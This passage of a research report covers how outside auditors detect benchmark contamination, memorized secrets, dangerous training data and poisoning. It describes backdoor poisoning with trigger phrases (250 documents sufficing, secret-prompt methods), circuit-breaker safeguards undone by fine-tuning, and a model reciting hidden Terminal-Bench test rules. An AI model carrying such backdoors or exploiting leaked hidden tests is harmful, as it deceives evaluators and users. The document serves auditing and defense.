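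To measure the effect on scores, the paper marks every leaked question as wrong and calls the result an Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among the four models. This penalty is severe because the model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them. The published figures allow a fairer comparison. The last two columns below show the points ERNIE earned on leaked questions and on other questions, each divided by that group's share of all questions.

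| Benchmark | Share leaked | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it had not recited. It may have trained on those too, or it may be good enough to solve most of them without having seen them. Either way, the Anti-Hack score mostly reflects how many questions leaked. It does not estimate what the model would score on an unseen test, which would require new questions, as in GSM1k.

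### Contamination during reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model never has to predict the text of the question or of an official solution. Training on a benchmark this way can therefore change the model's behaviour without lowering its loss on the benchmark's text, and most membership tests measure that loss.

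Tao, Wang and colleagues propose a test called Self-Critique in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025). The test is based on the idea that a model rewarded on a problem settles into one way of solving it.

1. Ask the model to solve the problem, and record how uncertain it was at each token.
2. Show it that solution, ask for a different one, and record the uncertainty again.
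3. Compare the two records. If they are very similar, the model has stuck to its first approach, which counts as a sign of training.

To test Self-Critique, researchers added half of the problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two kinds of logic puzzle to a large reinforcement-learning dataset. Existing tests were close to chance, and Self-Critique improved on their AUC by up to 30%. But each AIME set provides only 15 members and 15 non-members, which gives an AUC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.11, so most of the evidence has to come from the logic puzzles.

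In OLMo-DETECT, Self-Critique did no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.47 on OLMo 2's preference-training and reinforcement-learning data. Simpler tests did well on some of the reinforcement-learning problems, but the model had already been trained on many of those problems as ordinary text in mid-training. Self-Critique also requires the model's uncertainty at every token, so auditors with text-only access cannot use it.

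Reinforcement learning can also bring out contamination from an earlier training stage. Researchers had been puzzled that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards did little for Llama. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily only if the rewards were correct. They conclude that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. The completion results support this conclusion. However, the new problems were long calculations, which differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new, and part of the improvement on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the prompt format.

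For models that act as agents, the leaked material may be the hidden tests used to grade their work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a finding by Schaeffer and Räuker that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in 23.3% of its attempts, compared with none for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In the paper's own replication, an automatic judge found such statements on nine of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and one of 63 for Kimi-K3.

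Some of these rules could be guesses. In one task, the model had to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach, and it listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so the match is less surprising than it looks. K3.1 also kept following the old rule after Schaeffer and Räuker edited the task to contradict it, which is a stronger sign of contamination.

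### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Developers sometimes publish evidence against their own scores. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check each model's fix.

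OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 could see the official fix, a second model checked that it had not given too much away. All three of the questioned models reproduced details of some tasks, but OpenAI does not say how many.

The published examples vary in strength. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and the exact changed lines after receiving little more than the task's number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and some code from the Astropy project word for word, but the official fix had deleted those lines, and a model doing the task receives them anyway as part of the old code. This shows that Claude's training data included Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix.

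The best evidence of an inflated score comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task never mentioned. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

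OpenAI's case against the benchmark rested on flawed tasks as well as contamination. It reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

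### What an auditor may report

After a positive result, the auditor should claim only what the evidence supports. A low p-value from the order test is evidence that the model trained on the benchmark's questions in their published order, provided that the order was arbitrary. Long, exact recitation is evidence that those questions, and any answers recited with them, were in the training data in that form or one very close to it. A lower score on new or reworded questions is evidence only that the public score overstates how well the model does on them. The auditor can call that contamination if other evidence supports it, but none of these results shows that the developer meant to cheat.

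An auditor can sometimes check directly whether contamination changes a ranking. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of optimization problems taken from research papers, prompted each model to describe a paper's problem and algorithm from its title alone. GPT-5.6-Sol showed signs of prior exposure to 29 of the papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 30. Excluding every task for which any model showed such signs changed some positions in the middle of the ranking, but the leaders stayed the same.

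A report of a negative result should state what the test could have detected. Based on how their test performed on planted copies, Oren and colleagues consider it unlikely that most of the benchmarks appeared in their public models' training data more than two to ten times. An auditor who can see only a model's text output can conclude even less. They could report that "the model completed none of 200 questions from their first halves", but should add that the same prompts often fail on questions a model did train on. Neither result would justify calling the benchmark clean, because the developer could still have trained the model on translated or reworded questions, or rewarded it for answering the real ones.

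## Checking for memorized secrets from outside

A secret here is a string whose disclosure does harm, such as a password, a cloud access key, a credit card number or a line from someone's medical record. Someone worried about a leaked key has only one short string to test, so they can't combine weak evidence from hundreds of questions as the maker of a benchmark can. They need to know whether strangers could extract that string from the model.

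Membership tests are poorly suited to checking for memorized secrets. An auditor has to supply a text to get a score for it, so they can only check for secrets they already have, as a bank could with its own customers' card numbers. Unless the auditor runs the model on their own computers, the query also sends the secret to the company that provides the model, which may keep it.

*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a case in which someone pasted code containing a working key to an Amazon cloud account into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which others then mirrored about 18 times.

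An auditor can reduce the risk of revealing a secret to the provider while testing for it. A company can change a password and then test the old one, since the change doesn't affect whether the model memorized it. An auditor can send a nine-digit number along with 999 random ones in shuffled order. This still narrows the possibilities for the provider from a billion to 1,000, but it protects the number better than sending it alone. The auditor can also send only the text that comes before the secret and check on their own computer whether the model's output contains it.

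### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measure how well a model has memorized a secret by comparing it with every other string the secret could have been:

exposure(s) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(s)

Here |R| is the number of possible strings, and the rank is the secret's position when the auditor sorts them from most to least probable under the model. To test this, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. With a billion possible nine-digit numbers, the exposure depends on the rank as follows.

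| Rank among a billion numbers | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

The planted number ranked first. The second-ranked number, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about one-fifteenth as probable. Someone who guesses numbers from most to least probable under the model needs as many guesses as the secret's rank, so each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed.

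Exposure expresses the rank test for planted numbers on a logarithmic scale, with 2^(−exposure) equal to the rank divided by the number of candidates. A randomly drawn number that the model did not train on has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of an exposure of 10 or more. The same limit applies to secrets that nobody planted if a computer generated them at random, as with most access keys. It does not apply to passwords that people choose, since almost any model would rank "sunshine1" above a random string of the same length.

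For a secret, unlike a copyrighted text, it matters little whether the model learned it from the original page or from a copy.

Ranking a billion numbers takes too many queries, so Carlini and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The first is to rank the secret among a random sample of alternatives, as with planted numbers. If the secret is more probable than all 10,000 sampled alternatives, its exposure is probably above 11 but could be anywhere up to the maximum. The second is to fit a skewed bell curve to the log-probabilities of the alternatives and estimate what share of all candidates would be at least as probable as the secret. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed the true maximum, which indicates that the secret ranks first by a wide margin.

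Someone who knows only the format of a secret can recover it if its exposure is high enough. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that builds a number digit by digit, always extending the most probable partial number so far. For one fully memorized number, it needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across many models trained with a planted nine-digit number, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

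An auditor can run this search without already knowing the secret, but needs access to the model's probabilities. The search always ranks some number first, even if the model memorized none of them, so the auditor would have to confirm the result with someone who knows the real number.

The team also tested secrets that were already in real data. They used the emails of former employees of Enron, an energy company, which a US regulator had made public. Several of these employees had sent a credit card or social security number, and the team trained a separate small model on each one's emails. They recovered three of the ten numbers. All ten had exposures between 10 and 52, so even the seven they could not recover ranked far higher than a random number normally would.

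Large training sets can make a secret much harder to memorize. Google applied the method to Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on a billion word sequences. Phrases inserted into the training data once showed no sign of memorization, and those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. As the developer, Google could insert phrases and retrain the model, but an outsider has to work with the secrets that happen to be in the data.

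Researchers still use exposure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which audits models that predict people's movements, defines it the same way. But for most commercial language models, outsiders can no longer get the probabilities needed to calculate it.

### Extraction and the number of tries

In an extraction test, the auditor splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix and checks whether the model generates the suffix. In a common version, each part is 50 tokens long, the model picks the most probable token at every step, and only an exact match counts.

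*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this version can miss memorized text. In one example, the open model Pythia-12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix. It ranked the true next token second, so it wrote a different one and never returned to the original text. When the model instead sampled each token from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of writing the whole suffix correctly.

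That chance is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the prefix and the true tokens before it. Call it q. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the number of tries needed to succeed at least once with probability p is:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

| Chance per try (q) | Tries for a 50% chance of success | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
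| 16.2% | 4 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | about 69,000 | about 230,000 |

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues suggest comparing n with the number of queries an attacker could make, which a provider can limit. They don't propose a single safe value of n, because the acceptable risk depends on the information. For example, needing a thousand tries may not deter a thief who can check which of the resulting card numbers work.

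With probability access, the auditor can get the exact value of q in one pass over the text instead of making 230,000 tries, but has to send the whole text, including the secret. With text-only access, the auditor has to sample repeatedly but can keep the secret private by sending only the prefix.

Sampling also limits what an auditor can conclude from finding no match. If 1,000 tries produce no match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chance of a match on each try is below about 0.3%. That applies only to the prefix and settings they used, and a different prefix could have a much higher chance.

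### Likely members that nobody could extract

An auditor might hope to use membership scores to find the texts most at risk of extraction. Hayes and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 texts that LiRA had ranked as the most likely members, 713 of which were members. For each text, they calculated the chance that the model would produce the second 50 tokens when given the first 50.

None of the 713 members had a meaningful chance of extraction. Even the easiest one had about a one in 100,000 chance of being extracted per try, so it would take more than 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of success.

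The two measures can differ this much because LiRA detects a change in probability, while extraction requires the probability itself to be high. Suppose training raises the probability of a 50-token suffix from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. A test calibrated on models trained without the suffix could easily detect the change, but the model would still never write the suffix in practice. The Enron results show a similar gap. Every secret had an exposure of at least 10, but the team could extract only three.

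The LiRA experiment used a small model trained for one pass over its data, so a larger model or repeated texts could make more members extractable. The experiment still shows that an auditor should not report a high membership score as a leak.

### How memorization varies between models and texts

Researchers can use books to study this variation in detail. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters through each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they calculated the chance that the model, given the first half, would produce the second half exactly. They counted the passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1%.

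A 50-token suffix passes this threshold only if the model gives its tokens an average probability of about 87% (the geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply). Text that the model has not memorized almost never reaches this level.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues got the model to produce an almost perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from only its first few words.

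An average extraction rate across a model's training data would hide both this difference and a memorized password. The results for famous books may not carry over to secrets, though, because many websites quote Harry Potter, whereas a private key may appear in only one file. A model could therefore recite a novel without having memorized every email in its training data.

Counting only exact matches also understates how much a model has memorized. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all continuations close to the true suffix. They measure closeness by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the true suffix.

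One passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows the difference this makes. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact suffix, a 14.8% chance of writing a version that ended in an ellipsis instead of a full stop, and a 6.7% chance of writing another close version. The chance of getting one of these three is about 36%, and there are many more close versions.

A 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced, so checking all of them is impossible. Random sampling can take about 100,000 tries per passage to give a reliable estimate. Cooper and colleagues instead track the 20 or so most probable continuations as the text grows, then add up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. This takes about as much computation as 20 random tries and gives a lower bound on the true probability.

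For the largest OLMo 2 model and text from Wikipedia, 1.42% of passages counted as extracted with exact matching and 2.57% with near matches. Some passages with no chance of exact extraction had a more than 85% chance of coming out nearly word for word.

A test that allows near matches can accept a passage with the wrong password. In one example, Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits in 50 tokens, which could be enough to change the password. Requiring an exact match would reject a passage with the right password and one changed comma. An auditor looking for a credential should therefore search the output for the credential itself and ignore errors in the text around it. A looser match makes more sense for a home address or a medical note, which can do harm even with a few words changed.

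### When the model writes out a secret

As with the BIG-bench canary, a long random string in a model's output is strong evidence that the model memorized it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026) that researchers generally want at least 50 tokens before they accept an output as extracted. A random key can be far shorter than a passage of ordinary prose, because a model can predict much of the prose without having seen it but has no pattern from which to predict the key.

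How long a secret must be to make a chance match unlikely depends on how many tries the auditor makes and how many secrets they look for. Suppose a model invents nine-digit numbers at random. In 1,000 tries, the chance that it writes one particular number is one in a million. If the auditor compares the same 1,000 outputs with a list of 200,000 leaked numbers, the chance of at least one match is about 18%. For one particular four-digit PIN, the chance of a match in 1,000 tries is about 10%. A 40-character random key is long enough to make a chance match very unlikely in any realistic number of tries.

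The auditor also has to rule out the prompt, web search, uploaded files, and saved memory from earlier conversations as sources of the string. They should check that it is not a sample key from public documentation. If the auditor did not already know the secret, the owner or issuer needs to confirm that it is real, because models can easily invent strings in the right format.

Extraction has also recovered training data from deployed chat models. Cooper and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2023) for an example with private information and Ahmed and colleagues (2026) for one with copyrighted text. Lausson (2026) recalls in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that a simple request was once enough to make ChatGPT give out data. Such results prove that leaks happen, but the owner of a particular key can't learn from them how likely that key is to leak.

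Failing to extract a secret is much weaker evidence than extracting one, partly because the result can depend on a few characters in the prompt. Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence containing a social security number in one model's training data, and the model completed the number when they supplied its first two to four digits. In the experiment with 281265017, the planted number was the most probable candidate, but the most probable first digit was 0. A user who took the most probable digit at each step would therefore not have found the number.

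Checks for memorized secrets can fail for further reasons on chat models. The prefix method suits models that simply continue a text, as Cooper and colleagues point out, but a chat model tends to reply to the text instead. The provider may also train the model to refuse requests for personal data, or filter its answers. The secret could then still be in the model and come out in response to a different prompt or after the filter changes.

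### Searching the data directly

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for secrets without querying a model. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The scan covered 187 million files. By the company's own count, which Ayrey published in June 2026, 6,003 of the datasets contained 221,303 different credentials that still worked.

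Some of these could do serious damage, including 223 GitHub tokens that gave full write access to code projects and 318 Docker Hub tokens that let the holder replace software that other people download. Many others protected little of value. Of the databases that used MongoDB, a common database program, half held less than about 2.8 megabytes, and many had names that suggested tutorials or hobby projects.

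The scan does not show that any model trained on these credentials, let alone memorized them. Developers of large models may never have used many of the datasets on Hugging Face, and developers who did use them may have removed the keys first. The total also leaves out expired keys and personal records such as addresses, which a program cannot verify by logging in. The total is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of secrets in a particular model.

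Scanning a public dataset can find secrets that nobody knew to look for, which a membership test cannot do. If a scan finds a working key, its owner should cancel it immediately, whether or not any model has memorized it. Personal records are harder to deal with because nobody can cancel a medical history, so it matters more whether a model will repeat them.

### PANAME and the meaning of a clean result

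The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives companies a reason to test their models for memorized personal data. *PANAME* (2025), an announcement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, cites an opinion from the European Data Protection Board. According to the board, the law applies to many models trained on personal data because they can memorize it. To treat such a model as anonymous, and so outside the law, a company will very often have to show that the model resists attempts to extract the data.

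CNIL is developing PANAME, a software library for running these tests. Its partners are France's cybersecurity agency, a government unit for digital regulation and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), which invited organizations to try the library, describes membership inference and two other types of test. Attribute inference means trying to work out the rest of a record from part of it, such as someone's income from their age and postcode. Reconstruction means trying to recreate the record itself.

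The invitation also asked whether participants could give the library access to a model's internal values, and whether they could supply proxy models trained for comparison. Outside auditors rarely have either, so the library will probably be most useful to companies testing their own models.

CNIL uses the example of a medical classifier to describe unusually high confidence in a record as a strong sign that the model trained on it, and recommends confirming the suspicion with proxy models. Tests of language models need this confirmation because language models are also confident about ordinary text.

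CNIL and its partners released the first version of PANAME on December 7, 2026, as Lausson reports. About thirty companies had tried it beforehand, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library can test a model through a commercial interface or with full access to its parameters.

According to the same article, the partners warn that a negative result cannot definitively rule out a leak. A clean PANAME report therefore means only that the attacks in the library failed with the records, prompts and access the tester used. A company can cite the report to support a claim that its model is anonymous, but it will also need other evidence, such as records of what personal data it removed before training.

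## Checking for dangerous training data from outside

An auditor worried about dangerous training data often has no text to look for, unlike the owner of a leaked key, who has one exact string. For some of the worst material, having the text would be a crime.

Some dangerous material is illegal to possess, above all images of child sexual abuse. Some is technical writing that is legal to possess but could help someone make a weapon. Dangerous material also includes poisoned documents, which an attacker publishes in the hope that a developer will collect them and that they will change how the model behaves. An auditor might make three separate claims about each kind of material.

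| Material | Document | Topic | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | A particular known image was in the training data | The data included images of this sort | The model can generate such images |
| Technical writing | A particular paper was in the data | The data covered the subject | The model can give useful help with it |
| Poisoned documents | A particular planted page was in the data | The data included many pages planted for the same purpose | The attacker's trigger changes the model's behaviour |

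None of these claims implies the others. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues put 100 poisoned documents into models' training data and the attack failed, so the data contained the documents but the models lacked the ability. Training on a topic may also produce little ability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model whose training data included material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It answered 33.7% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

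An ability can also come from outside the developer's data. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes offenders who further train ordinary image generators on abuse images. The altered model's abilities are not evidence about the original training data. A developer can also leave out one paper while other texts cover the same topic in different words.

### Training with and without the dangerous text

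The cleanest way to link a model's ability to its training data is to train the model twice, with and without the material in question. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless but cover subjects close to the dangerous ones, so the score is a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

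The filter used key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training. A milder version passed those documents to a classifier and kept the ones labeled harmless.

| Filter | Hazard questions, choices shown | Hazard questions, each answer scored alone | General knowledge |
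|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Key terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Key terms, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on either set of hazard questions. When the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, filtering lowered its score to that level, with little or no loss of general knowledge.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects, and the models still resisted relearning them after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

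Filtering did not stop models from using information in their prompts. When given a paper's abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with web search might therefore help with a subject that was never in its training data. Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, than for behaviour that requires no precise knowledge.

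### When an ability test can stand in for a data test

These results suggest that if a model without search or supplied documents answers ordinary biology questions well but does no better than guessing on hazardous ones, its developer probably trained it on little text about the hazardous topics. The comparison with ordinary biology matters because a weak model will fail both sets of questions.

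The auditor also has to rule out knowledge the model has but does not show. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal response to hazardous text. The two gave similar results under ordinary questioning, but a little fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. An auditor who can download a model can run this check, but one with only black-box access cannot tell whether the model never learned the material or was trained to suppress it.

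A high score is harder to interpret. On the full WMDP-Bio set, always picking the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, yet models trained on their filtered data scored about 35% with the choices shown. That score could come from documents the filter missed, from harmless biology, or from clues left in the questions.

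In one failed experiment, the researchers wrote false versions of the hazardous documents and trained filtered models on them, expecting the scores to fall. Fine-tuning on the false text often raised the scores instead. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at exploiting clues in the test, so a rising score may not mean that the data contained the correct facts.

An average over many questions also cannot reveal a single document. The version that scores each answer alone has 1,076 questions, so a paper that supplied the answer to one of them would move the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ability tests are therefore reasonable evidence about whether the training data covered a body of knowledge, but nearly useless for determining whether it included a particular paper. For an auditor concerned about misuse, the model's ability usually matters more than which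 documents it was trained on.

### What outsiders can confirm about a developer's filter

Chen and colleagues filtered Anthropic's data with a small language model that scored each document for harmfulness. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 percentage points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. Scores on standard tests of other knowledge did not drop significantly.

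Chen and colleagues also report a result that should make auditors cautious about claims based on a filter's accuracy. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a larger model following written instructions. When they added it as a second filtering step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They think real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones.

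An outsider can check very little of this. Chen and colleagues do not identify the models, publish the filter, report what share of documents it removed, or say whether any released version of Claude used it. Even with access to the filtered model, an auditor would need an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison, because a score of 30.8% alone could come from a filtered model or from a slightly weaker one trained on all the data.

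O'Brien and colleagues found that other leading developers had also mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025), "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for an open-weight model. Because anyone can download that model, outsiders could at least try the fine-tuning check on it. They could try it on a closed model only if the company offered fine-tuning through its interface, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 Turbo when Souly and colleagues ran their experiments.

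### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery of illegal training data came from examining a public dataset, not from querying a model. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned web images. Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

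Child protection organizations keep lists of file hashes for images they have already identified as abuse. Thiel compared these lists with the dataset. An ordinary hash matches only an identical file, so he also used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose hashes still match after small changes to an image. Classifiers and a search for similar images found more candidates, which outside parties then verified. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images.

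LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it and ran its own search (LAION, 2024). It used about 16 million hashes from two child protection organizations, along with a further list from Thiel, and found 2,236 matching links. These included the 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live, and most of the others were probably dead. LAION did not have to open any links because it had computed hashes for the whole dataset in early 2023 to stop anyone from inserting false images.

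LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to abuse material its partners knew about. The total number of abuse images in the dataset could be higher, because new images and altered copies of known ones may have no matching hash.

The search also did not show which models had trained on the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory wrote that image generators were trained directly on them, but searching the dataset cannot establish this for a given model. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Outsiders could not check this claim because they did not have the filtered set.

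Without an open dataset, even basic facts can take months to emerge. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 reports marked "Generative AI" with the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that these were hash matches in data Amazon had collected for training. None involved AI-generated material, though the press and politicians took the reports to mean a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon later said that its deliberately loose matching produced a high percentage of false positives. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that the company removed the content before training, but child safety officials said it had not told them where the files came from.

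### Limits on holding and submitting the material

A membership test could not have replaced the hash search. An auditor can search a dataset using only hashes, but a model needs the image itself to compute a loss, so the auditor would have to possess the image and perhaps send it to a company. Trying to extract a training image would be no safer, because a successful attempt would produce an illegal image. The UK government states that creating, possessing or distributing such images is a crime, including AI-generated ones.

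The 2026 Act allows ministers to authorize some organizations to test what image generators can do. When the government announced the plan, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described testers who would check before release whether a model could produce abuse images. Such a test would measure the model's ability, but it would not directly show whether the developer trained it on abuse images.

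Holding technical papers is usually legal, but a collection of the most dangerous ones would be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, and researchers have to apply for access to the collection they took their key terms from. An auditor who submits such text to a commercial service also discloses it to the provider and may trigger a safety filter, and a refusal would not show whether the model was trained on the text. Auditors therefore mostly rely on harmless proxy questions, although they learn less about the model's dangerous knowledge from the answers.

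### Poisoned documents

An auditor checking for poisoned documents usually doesn't know what to look for. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a fixed number of poisoned documents, which taught the models to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

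Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents an attacker controls matters far more than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be infeasible for a large model. The number also mattered far more than the share in fine-tuning, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

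The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the attack would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

A membership test cannot find such documents because the auditor has to supply the text, which only the attacker has. DyePack, which plants unusual phrases in a benchmark, relies on a similar effect but works because the benchmark's maker knows the phrases.

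Ordinary evaluations are unlikely to detect a poisoned model, since it behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Guessing the trigger is impractical unless it is short. Trying all of the roughly 141 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, at 1,000 a second, would take about 4,500 years. Guesses that come close to the trigger may not help either. When Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking triggers on models with other planted behaviours, the models mostly behaved normally.

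If a leak or a tip reveals the trigger, the auditor can easily check for the behaviour by running the same prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the replies. A clear difference shows that the model has the behaviour, but not which documents caused it or whether the attacker planted them on the web or among the fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues also cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt without either the prompt or the response appearing in the training data. Even a full search of that data for the trigger would find nothing.

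### Estimating the mix of data

Outsiders can sometimes learn about the training data as a whole from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies often publish it so that customers can estimate their costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relies on how most tokenizers are built. Starting from single bytes, developers repeatedly find the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text and merge it into a new token. The published list of merges therefore records which pair was the most frequent at each step.

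Suppose an auditor has equal-sized samples from each category of text, such as English and Python code. Let aᵢ be the unknown share of category i, and let cᵢ(pair) be how often a pair occurs in its sample after the earlier merges. Then at every step:

Σ aᵢ × cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ aᵢ × cᵢ(any other pair)

For example, suppose two spaces in a row occur 5 times in the English sample and 70 times in the code, while "t" followed by "h" occurs 90 times in the English and 10 times in the code. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, then 70a + 5(1 − a) must be at least 10a + 90(1 − a), where a is the share of code. So at least 59% of the text was code. Thousands of later merges add limits that narrow the range. Because the auditor's samples never match the real data exactly, the method finds the shares that violate the limits least.

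Hayase and colleagues tested their estimates on tokenizers they had trained themselves. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for the shares of ten languages in the training text and 1.3 points for the shares of five domains, such as books, web pages and code. The language error rose to 1.7 points when they based the estimates on Wikipedia instead of the kind of web text the tokenizer was trained on. They also estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English and that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code.

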